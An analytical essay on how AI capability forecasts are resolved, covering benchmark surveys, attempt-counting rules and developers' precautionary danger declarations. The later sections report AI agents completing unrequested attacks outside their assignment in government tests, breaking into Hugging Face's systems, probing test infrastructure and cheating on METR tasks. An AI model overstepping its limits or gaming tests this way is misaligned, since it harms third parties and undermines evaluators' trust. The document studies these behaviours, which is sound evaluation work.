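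OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents on its own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Neither group reached a minimum level of 50%. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 already had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks in February. Someone who forecast METR's figure perfectly could therefore have badly misled a research manager at OpenAI. Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them.

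In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. The figures support his conclusion about the level of performance, but they are weaker evidence of slow progress, because the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. OpenAI's tasks also differ from METR's in ways other than realism, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from any one difference.

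Many decisions are yes or no. A developer that will add security measures once a model succeeds in 50% of attempts at a dangerous task needs to know the probability that the model will reach 50%. A forecaster can have a good average CRPS because she predicts low success rates accurately, yet still judge that probability poorly. A threshold-weighted CRPS is a compromise that can give more weight to levels near the one that matters, but whoever chooses the weights must still decide which levels matter.

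## How published AI forecasts have been resolved

The Cybench forecast in the previous section resembled one from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. In the survey, 421 people predicted between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. The organisers published their resolution rules and a progress report in May, so outsiders can see how much the results depended on those rules.

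### Five benchmark forecasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the median forecasts with the scores at the end of the year.

| Benchmark | Score before the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
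| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1, so systems can score above 1.

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The FrontierMath median was accurate partly by luck, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open and the record jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterward.

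Each question asked for the best score that any system would achieve, so nobody had to choose a minimum level. Respondents could also give 80% intervals, and about 110 to 150 did so on each question. The interval contained the outcome for 87% of them on RE-Bench, 87% on SWE-bench Verified, 86% on OSWorld, 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. These percentages are only weak evidence of good calibration, because they depend on just five outcomes, one for each benchmark. A different Cybench result, for example, could have changed the 70% a great deal.

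### Which attempts counted

The organisers accepted a published score only if it met two general conditions, which are listed in a copy of the question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market (*What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*). The AI system had to have no systematic advantage over the people it was compared with, and its computing power had to cost no more than paying a person to do the task equally well.

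The first condition led to a different attempt rule for each benchmark, depending on what the human participants had been allowed to do.

| Benchmark | Best of several attempts? | Organisers' reason |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Accepted | People could also see their scores as they worked |
| Cybench | Accepted, up to ten attempts | Competition teams can usually submit several answers |
| SWE-bench Verified | Refused | Software engineers don't have the hidden tests |
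| OSWorld | Refused | Human testers apparently had one attempt |
| FrontierMath | Refused | Mathematicians usually have to give one answer |

The Cybench question counted the best of ten attempts at each task. This is a detection rule because one success is enough, and it can produce a far higher score than a single attempt would. A forecaster who missed this clause could have been forecasting a very different number.

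On RE-Bench, the starting score of 0.61 came from taking the best of 128 half-hour attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at each task. Manifold's copy of the RE-Bench question sets no limit on the number of attempts, so only the cost condition prevented a developer from running thousands. The 128 attempts cost about $1,300, compared with about $1,500 for a typical human expert, who scored 0.66 in eight hours.

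The organisers took the opposite approach to o3's reported score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, rejecting it because they understood it to be the best of five attempts (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). According to Manifold's copy of the SWE-bench question, automatically choosing the best attempt requires the benchmark's tests, which an engineer fixing a real problem would not have. Without that score, the official record at the end of 2024 was 62%. If the survey had asked whether any system would reach 70% by then, the answer would have been no under this rule, but yes if the o3 score had counted. Epoch AI's later comparison nevertheless gives 71.7% as the score after o3's announcement.

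Results are harder to classify when a system combines several attempts without seeing the right answer. In the comments on Manifold's copy of the FrontierMath question, traders argued over a 32% score that OpenAI had reported for o3-mini, more than double the score in Epoch AI's test. One trader thought OpenAI might have run many attempts and let the system compare them, which he considered a legitimate use of computing power. Another thought the score was meaningless because other models had not been given the same treatment. An earlier market had already resolved to "above 30%" because of the 32% score. The survey's final figure of 40.7% came from Epoch AI's tests, but its starting figure of 24% came from OpenAI's, so part of the apparent progress during the year reflects the change of evaluator.

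### Gaps between the question and the measurement

The RE-Bench question specified the original seven tasks, but the top score came from a test of Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. The Cybench question specified the original 40 tasks. Ajeya Cotra, reviewing her own survey answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, writes that Anthropic had set up only 39 and that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of them. Including the missing task would have changed the score from about 82% to either 80% or 82.5%.

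OSWorld was a bigger problem because a major update in July 2025 changed most of its tasks. A trader commenting on Manifold's copy of the OSWorld question compared scores on the old and new versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 26–28% to about 36%, while an OpenAI system's score fell from 36% to about 31%. Eli Lifland, who was in charge of resolving the survey, first said he would use the original version or estimate what the score on it would have been, but the final figure appears to come from the new version.

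Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The correction doubled the median forecaster's error, from 6.3 points to 12.6. The corrected figure also falls under a different option in Manifold's market, 70–80% instead of 60–70%.

Some starting figures were wrong too. The organisers told respondents that the Cybench record was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast of 62% was 27 points above the stated record. The same gain from 45% would have given 72% and halved the error. The survey also listed the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the stated figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about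 $22 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion.

### Expecting laboratories to keep quiet

Some respondents also lowered their Cybench forecasts because they expected laboratories to avoid publishing a high hacking score, which they thought would bring unwelcome scrutiny. Epoch AI found this reasoning in many of the few dozen explanations that people had submitted. Anthropic nevertheless published a high score.

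This was a mistake about reporting, and such a mistake can worsen the score of a forecaster who was right about capability. Suppose she thought there was an 80% chance that some system would be able to score above 75%, but only a 60% chance that its developer would publish the score if it did. She would give a published score above 75% a probability of 48%. If one appeared, her Brier score would be 0.27, compared with 0.04 if she had ignored the risk of non-publication and forecast 80%.

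The stale starting figure, doubts about capability and doubts about publication all pushed forecasts in the same direction. Only a few dozen respondents explained their forecasts in writing, so nobody can separate these effects for the rest. A follow-up question about what a system would score if its developer published everything would have separated doubts about capability from doubts about publication.

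### Forecasts that were too high

Several forecasts of SWE-bench Verified scores, made in different ways, were too high. The survey's median forecast was 88%, but the outcome was 80.9%. *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted 85% by mid-2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used release dates to predict models' chess-style ratings, and those ratings to predict benchmark scores. They predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and agents with little elicitation 54%. The prediction for the best agents was about six points too high. A record score cannot be used to check the other prediction, because it doesn't measure how the same models perform in a simple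 set-up. The 33-point gap between the two forecasts is much larger than the error in the first, so if a question had not specified the level of elicitation, a forecast could have looked badly wrong even if the method worked well.

All of these are forecasts of an average success rate. Their errors do not seem to come from unpublished results, since developers eagerly published scores on this benchmark and Anthropic often put it first when announcing new models. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had kept scores near 80%, because earlier analyses had found errors in only 5–10% of them. Later evidence makes faulty problems a more plausible explanation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.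 That is about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems. If no correct solution to those problems could pass, the highest possible score would be about 84%, below both the survey's median and the prediction by Pimpale and colleagues.

That ceiling is approximate. Epoch AI found that at least one model had solved 87% of the problems across its own tests, and OpenAI's audit found that models had seen some of the problems in training. Still, the forecasts probably look too optimistic about AI partly because forecasters trusted the benchmark too much.

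### Whether OpenAI would report a "High" risk

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would report a system with a "High" score for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk by the end of 2025. The score had to describe the system before OpenAI added safeguards. The median forecast was 30%.

Under OpenAI's 2023 safety framework, a model counted as "High" if it could enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or if it could give someone with basic training in a relevant field meaningfully better help in creating a CBRN threat. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this framework with one that had a category for biological and chemical capabilities but none for CBRN as a whole. The new framework also dropped persuasion, the subject of another survey question.

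In May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the persuasion and CBRN questions would both resolve as ambiguous. The final results leave persuasion unscored but list CBRN as yes. Epoch AI explained that GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar", meaning the 2023 definition. That is a judgement about the model's capabilities, but the question was about what OpenAI would report. OpenAI had been treating its leading models as High in the new biological and chemical category since July, but as a precaution.

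There is a reasonable argument for each possible answer.

| Interpretation | Outcome | Brier score for a 30% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A model met the old definition, or the new "High" label is close enough | yes | 0.49 |
| OpenAI never reported a "High" score for CBRN | no | 0.09 |
| The framework behind the question no longer existed | ambiguous | not scored |

The choice also affects how accurate forecasts of AI risks seem to have been in general. OpenAI had reported "Medium" scores for cybersecurity and model autonomy before it changed the framework, so those two questions clearly resolved yes. The median forecasts for them were 60% and 65%. If the CBRN question is resolved yes, the average Brier score of the medians on the three questions is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question. If it is resolved no, the average is 0.12, and if it is left out, the average is 0.14.

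Epoch AI thinks forecasters mainly underestimated how much models could help people without expert knowledge. It gives less weight to forecasters' doubts about whether OpenAI would report a higher risk, since those doubts would have affected forecasts for the other categories too. The submitted explanations support this view, but the outcome is weak evidence for it. If OpenAI applied the "High" label because it could not rule the capability out, a forecaster who doubted that models had the capability may have been right.

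A copy of the question on Metaculus shows how differently people could read it. *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) had nine forecasters and a median of 40% in July 2025. A year later, the forecast was 10% and the question was still unresolved, more than six months after the scheduled date. The technology was improving quickly, so the fall probably doesn't reflect a change of mind about it. The forecasters may have decided that OpenAI would never again issue a score called CBRN. A 10% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.81 if Metaculus follows the survey and resolves the question yes, or 0.01 if it resolves the question no.

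The ambiguity may not have caused the delay. Metaculus resolved its copies of the cybersecurity and model autonomy questions as yes, but its copies of the Cybench and SWE-bench Verified questions were also unresolved in mid-2026, months after the survey had settled both.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that Lifland decided the survey's resolutions and chose the scoring method, so he kept his own entry anonymous on the leaderboard. A single resolver is more likely to treat similar cases alike, but everyone's score then depends on that person's judgement.

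### Questions that depend on an announcement

Several other platform questions resolve when a laboratory says that a model has reached a danger level. The resolver can then check a public document, but the laboratory decides when to publish it and what the level means.

Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025) asks when OpenAI will first report "High" and "Critical" biological and chemical capabilities. In November 2025 the forecast for "High" was still April 2026, although OpenAI had begun treating models as "High" in July. It is unclear whether treating a model as "High" counts as reporting that it has "achieved" that level. The question also had only one forecaster, so nobody may have updated it.

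The same difficulty affects Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*, which resolves on Anthropic's own report. ASL-4 is the fourth level of protection in Anthropic's safety policy. According to the market's background notes, Anthropic activated the third level because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a CBRN threshold. If Anthropic activates ASL-4 for the same reason, the market could resolve yes without anyone having shown that the capability exists. The announcement would have a high false-alarm rate as a test of capability (see the third section).

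A question could also resolve no when a dangerous model exists but its developer has acknowledged the danger only in general terms. In the comments on Manifold's *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production*, a trader predicted that even if internal tests justified a yes, the laboratory would say only that its models had a concerning capacity to help with such work. The question's creator replied that this would be too vague, but that an announcement of rigorous experiments showing expert-level knowledge would incline him towards yes.

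In one Manifold market, traders predict which of OpenAI's original "High" thresholds an AI system, released or not, will meet first. The market resolves when the question's author is at least 90% confident of the answer, and no laboratory has to confirm it. This is closer to a question about capability, but traders have to predict what one person will come to believe, and that person learns about unreleased systems mostly from laboratories.

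### Ten predictions that their author scored

Cotra's forecasts show that resolution can take a lot of judgement even when one person both writes and scores the predictions. In the 2025 survey she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark and badly underestimated annualised revenue (December's revenue multiplied by 12), predicting about $17 billion when the result was $30.5 billion. She had misread the question as asking for revenue over the whole year, which was close to $17 billion. She concluded that the misreading had made no difference, because she had multiplied the survey's starting figure by the growth she expected.

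In January 2026 she listed ten tasks that AI might achieve by the end of the year. She gave five of them a probability of about 80% and the five harder ones about 20%. In August she reviewed all ten in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

| Area | 80% prediction | August status | 20% prediction | August status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
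| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a typical ten-year-old | done | Slay the Spire 2, with a top player's win rate | not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | close | A festival-quality film of over ten minutes | not done |
| Making games | A simple two-hour visual novel | probably done | An excellent text adventure or visual novel | not done |
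| Mathematics | Hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | done | A paper for a top journal or conference | ambiguous |

Most of these predictions work like detection rules, since one good birthday party or film would be enough to show the capability. The Slay the Spire prediction needs a threshold rule, because a win rate takes many games to measure. In one project that Cotra cites, agents won 6 of 10 games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 games two levels higher. Cotra did not set exact attempt budgets. In doubtful cases, she would allow spending on computing power up to about what a person would charge for the task. For tasks that are hard to test, she would rely on the judgement of well-informed friends.

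Fable thought that an AI had probably already organised a child's party but that nobody had documented it. Sol thought it probably hadn't happened. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view but marked the prediction as unclear, partly because an AI system that can organise a party might exist but cost more to set up and run than anyone wants to spend on one. She was much more confident that AI had not yet planned an entire wedding, because she expected that she would have heard about the first one. The lack of news is therefore much stronger evidence against the wedding than against the party.

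One reason to discount Fable's answer is that it also judged at first that an AI had made the four-minute film, but when Cotra asked both models for specific examples, they returned only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. An AI assistant's answer that something has probably happened can help a resolver decide where to look, but the resolver still needs an example.

The mathematics prediction, which required a publishable paper, raised a different problem. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof-checking software had verified. Cotra was ready to count the prediction as met until several people objected that AI agents could not explain their research well enough to write the paper. She decided that they had met it "in spirit", since she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics when she made it, but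 readers of the original prediction could not have known that.

These two decisions could greatly change her score. Suppose nothing else changed before the end of the year and the visual novel counted as a success.

| Party | Mathematics paper | Average Brier score on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.16 |
| yes | no | 0.10 |
| no | yes | 0.22 |
| yes | yes | 0.16 |

The best and worst results differ by a factor of more than two, although AI capabilities are the same in every row. In the last row, four of the five 80% predictions and one of the five 20% predictions come true, as a calibrated forecaster would expect. Cotra thought that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She also noted that she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

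### Earlier contests and a virology test

Uncertainty about the rules explains much of the apparent error on some of the survey's questions. The errors in several earlier forecasts were too large for such uncertainty to explain.

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks over the next few years. He reviewed the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). On MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecast for mid-2022 was 12.7%, and Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Progress on a test of robustness to misleading images was slower than expected.

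Minerva's score on MATH came from sampling many answers to each problem and choosing the most common one. With a single answer it scored 33.6%. A majority vote doesn't require the answer key, unlike taking the best of several attempts, so even the AI Digest rules for FrontierMath would probably allow it. Counting only single answers would have cut the forecasters' error from 38 points to 21, but their forecast would still have been far too low, mostly because they underestimated the model's capability.

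In a 2022 tournament on existential risk run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median was 2035 among superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 2030 among AI experts. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level scores in July 2025. The question used a threshold rule, and the competition sets the threshold each year. Because of this, and because the results were public within days, doubts about reporting can explain little of the five-to-ten-year error.

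A later study from the institute asked biologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters about AI and biological risk. One capability in the study was matching a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that participants did not expect the capabilities they were asked about until at least 2030, but research with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio indicated that some already existed. OpenAI's o3 seems to have matched the virologists on the test by April 2025. The forecasters were therefore wrong about models already in use or close to release. Part of this error arose because nobody had yet published the comparison, so faster testing would have detected the capability and corrected that part without better forecasting.

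The participants also estimated the hazard itself. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the annual risk of a deadly epidemic caused by people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities. An epidemic is a single event, so a detection rule applies, but finding out which estimate is better will take a very long time. After a year without such an epidemic, the two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.000009 and 0.0002. Even if the higher estimate is right, the chance of no such epidemic in ten years is 86%.

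## How laboratories and evaluators declare that a capability has been reached

A forecast that resolves on a laboratory's report, like the survey question on CBRN risk in the previous section, depends on how the laboratory reaches its conclusion. The laboratory's safety policy describes a dangerous capability in words, but its tests produce scores and single successes, so someone at the company has to judge whether the results fit that description.

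### From a test result to a declaration

A capability threshold in a developer's safety policy describes something a model could do that would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

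The word "many" implies a minimum level, but the policy gives no number. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one extremely high.

Developers could instead set a limit on the risk itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give an example from US aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. They consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to base decisions on. They recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds.

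At OpenAI, a declaration takes four steps:

1. Staff run automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold.
2. They put the results in a report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them.
3. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, decides that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decides that it has not, or asks for deeper research such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts.
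4. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the group's recommendations.

The first step uses a numerical threshold, but the third relies on what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment". A model can therefore pass every test without being declared to have the capability, or be declared to have it after failing some tests. Forecasters have to predict this judgement as well as the test scores.

### A rule that says yes when absence cannot be shown

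A precautionary declaration is a developer's decision to treat a model as having a capability because nobody can show that the capability is absent. It follows a third rule, besides detection and threshold rules.

One way to make the rule exact is to use the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate. If that figure is at or above the minimum level, the tests have not ruled the capability out, so the answer is yes. The table applies all three rules with a minimum level of 50%.

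| Successes | Upper end of interval | Detection rule | Threshold rule | Precautionary rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 60% | no | no | yes |
| 0 of 10 | 31% | no | no | no |
| 3 of 10 | 65% | yes | no | yes |
| 9 of 30 | 49% | yes | no | no |
| 6 of 10 | 88% | yes | yes | yes |

In the first row, the answer is yes even though the model never succeeded. More attempts make a yes more likely under a detection rule, but under a precautionary rule they make it less likely if the true success rate is below the minimum level. Under the precautionary rule, an untested model gets a yes by default, and for a hazard with a minimum level of 1%, a no would require about 370 straight failures.

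Developers judge informally whether a capability has been reached, instead of calculating an interval, and their judgement depends on how much they trust their tests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can prove a capability is present but can never provide strong evidence that it is absent, because better elicitation might reveal it. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in its first test. With new supporting software, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when given several attempts.

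If Barnett and Thiergart are right, a developer that applied the precautionary rule literally would have to declare every capability present in every model. OpenAI does not do this. In February 2026, it concluded that its tests could "rule out" a High level of AI self-improvement for a model it was treating as High in cybersecurity. In practice, "cannot rule out" seems to mean that the usual reasons for concluding that a model lacks a capability are no longer convincing.

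### What OpenAI declared, and on what evidence

| Date | Model and level | OpenAI's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent, High in biology | no definitive evidence; treated as High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cybersecurity | cannot rule it out; treated as High |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity | cannot rule it out |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Critical in cybersecurity | meets the threshold |

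The High threshold in biology requires a model to give meaningful help to a novice, meaning someone with basic relevant training, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use software, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, the model scored below the median expert's 42%. On another, it scored above the 80th-percentile expert's 63% but below the experts' consensus score of 80%. Seven outside experts thought the model could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but that novices would still need practical skills and that its mistakes could set back a semi-experienced user by months.

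OpenAI argued that earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that a series of small improvements could carry a model across it even if no single step looked important. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the company's tests, notes that the model performed similarly to its predecessor o3, which OpenAI had not classed as High. Someone forecasting from the scores alone would therefore have had little reason to expect the declaration that month. OpenAI made the same argument for GPT-5 the following month.

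The evidence for GPT-5.3-Codex was more systematic. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) identifies three skills that were necessary for every severe cyberattack OpenAI had studied, and assigns a test to each skill.

| Skill | Test | What OpenAI measured |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional hacking puzzles | pass@12, from 16 attempts |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench (flaws in web applications) | average success over three attempts |
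| Complete attacks | Cyber Range (simulated networks) | at least one success in 16 attempts |

The first and third tests use detection rules. On the Cyber Range, a model with a success rate of only 4.2% has an even chance of passing a scenario. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios, while its predecessor GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight. On CVE-Bench, they scored 90% and 87%, respectively.

GPT-5.2-Codex missed the High level because it was not consistent enough. If that judgment was based on CVE-Bench, the difference was about three successes in 102 runs, well within random variation.

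OpenAI considers strong results on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. Failing any one of them can rule a model out. Passing all three removes the main reason to withhold the label, but doesn't establish that the model has reached High. When Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, gave GPT-5.3-Codex a set of long attack scenarios called CyScenarioBench, the model solved none of them, which was evidence against labeling it High.

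In November 2025, OpenAI forecast that its models would cross the High threshold in cybersecurity "in the near future". The February declaration does not show that any model had crossed the threshold, although it makes the forecast look accurate.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level for Astra, citing preliminary tests from the previous few days and expert views. The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. A question with a 31 August deadline would have resolved yes only if precautionary declarations counted.

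OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains most of the evidence. The company's own experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system, without guidance. Astra first broke into the browser after 29 hours, but that version lacked some of the usual protections. It succeeded against the official release after another 12 hours. It broke into the operating system's core in less than 12 hours.

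Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks that involved real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model. Some of Astra's successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest tasks.

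The two sets of results may be compatible, because OpenAI's experts let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. One successful attack proves that Astra can defeat a hardened browser, but the definition refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to generalise from a few. Generalising is reasonable for a company deciding on safeguards. A resolver who needed, say, ten named systems could not have resolved the question as yes from the published evidence.

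The same system card describes Astra's level in biology in two ways. Its summary says that Astra "reaches" the High level, while the detailed section concludes that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High" and that laboratory studies may change this. A resolver deciding whether OpenAI has reported a model that reached High could find support for either answer.

### How refusals changed the biology result

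OpenAI's models refuse some questions about dangerous biology, so a low score may reflect safety training instead of ignorance. OpenAI therefore also reports scores that count every refusal as a success.

| Test | Astra's score | Refusals counted as successes | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
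| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passes three of the four tests if refusals count as successes, and two otherwise. OpenAI cites the higher figure in its decision.

The tacit-knowledge test has 60 questions. Astra answered 38 correctly, and OpenAI counted another 16 refusals or partial answers as correct. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores. If OpenAI had left out all 16, the score would have been 38 of 44, or 86%, which would also pass.

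The choice of threshold matters just as much. OpenAI sets the threshold for this test at 80%, the score of the experts' consensus answers, whereas for the other three tests it uses the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. In 2025 OpenAI put the 80th-percentile expert at 63% on this test. By that standard, Astra passes narrowly even if its refusals count as failures.

Counting refusals as successes is sensible for a company that wants to avoid missing a danger, but it means safety training can raise a score. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores to more frequent refusals rather than greater ability. Someone could therefore have correctly forecast a sharp rise in the adjusted score while overestimating how much the model's ability would improve.

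Anthropic has two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, the second of which concerns novel weapons. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, it treats CB-1 as reached but not CB-2. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. A forecast question about whether a model has reached a level can therefore resolve as no even when the developer acknowledges that the model is dangerous.

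OpenAI also decided not to assign Astra its higher biological level, after the model scored below the threshold on all four tests of biological design. It scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60 on one test and 0.45 against 0.75 on another. OpenAI calls most of these thresholds preliminary and difficult to set.

### A first success and a success rate

Government evaluators don't have to decide whether to release a model, so they can publish results without declaring a level, but they still have to choose which result to emphasise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) called Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview the first model to finish a simulated 32-step cyberattack. The model had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10.

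Under a detection rule, the answer was already yes with the first version. With a minimum level of 50%, the answer changed from no to yes with the second version. This change is weak evidence of improvement, because if both versions had the same success rate, the later one would do at least this much better by chance about 18% of the time.

Which model is declared "first" also depends on how many attempts each model gets. An earlier model with a 5% success rate would fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time. With more attempts, that model might have been declared first instead.

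AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which can rank models differently. For example, a model that finishes all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten and stops after eight in the others averages 10.4 steps. A model that always stops after step 30 has a much higher average but has never completed the attack. A forecaster who wants to know how close models are to a first success would learn more from the second model's average, but only if the last two steps are no harder than the rest.

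### Counts and rates of harmful behaviour

For hazards, AISI reports both individual unsanctioned actions and how often models launch attacks that nobody requested. A count is enough for a detection rule, but judging how common the behaviour is also requires knowing the number of opportunities. Ten unsanctioned actions in 100 runs would be alarming, while ten in a million might be hard to distinguish from labelling errors.

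Evaluators can compare models by how often each shows a behaviour. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A detection rule gives yes for both models, but a rule that requires a rate of at least 10% gives yes only for Astra. At a rate of 6.3%, a test of only ten runs would have missed Sol's behaviour about half the time.

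In OpenAI's own test, the two models ranked in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them some of the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and checked whether they tried to break into the surrounding security infrastructure instead. Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI designed this test after a July incident in which its agents, while working on the same benchmark, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

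Both results can be correct, since they measure responses to different temptations. Even if OpenAI had run 100 tests, seeing no attempts would only put an upper limit of about 3% on the attempt rate in that situation, and would be little evidence about others. In a note added to the system card on 9 September, OpenAI acknowledged that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A forecast that Astra would be less prone to unauthorised attacks than Sol would have come true on OpenAI's test and failed on AISI's.

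OpenAI reports jailbreak results for different attempt budgets. With a budget of n attacks, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, which makes this a detection rule for the hazard. A forecaster can use the result for the budget that matches her question.

### Cheating and test software

AI agents sometimes reach the required result in a way the test's designers did not intend. An evaluator can count such a run as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated cheating. The largest estimate is at least 23 times the smallest, a difference equivalent to a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months.

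METR does not consider these figures robust, and its warning about measurements above 16 hours applies to the two larger ones. Still, a question with a minimum level of 16 hours would resolve no under the first estimate and yes under the others. How to count cheating depends on the purpose of the forecast. A manager who wants finished work should count it as failure, but for a question about hazards, cheating may be the behaviour that matters.

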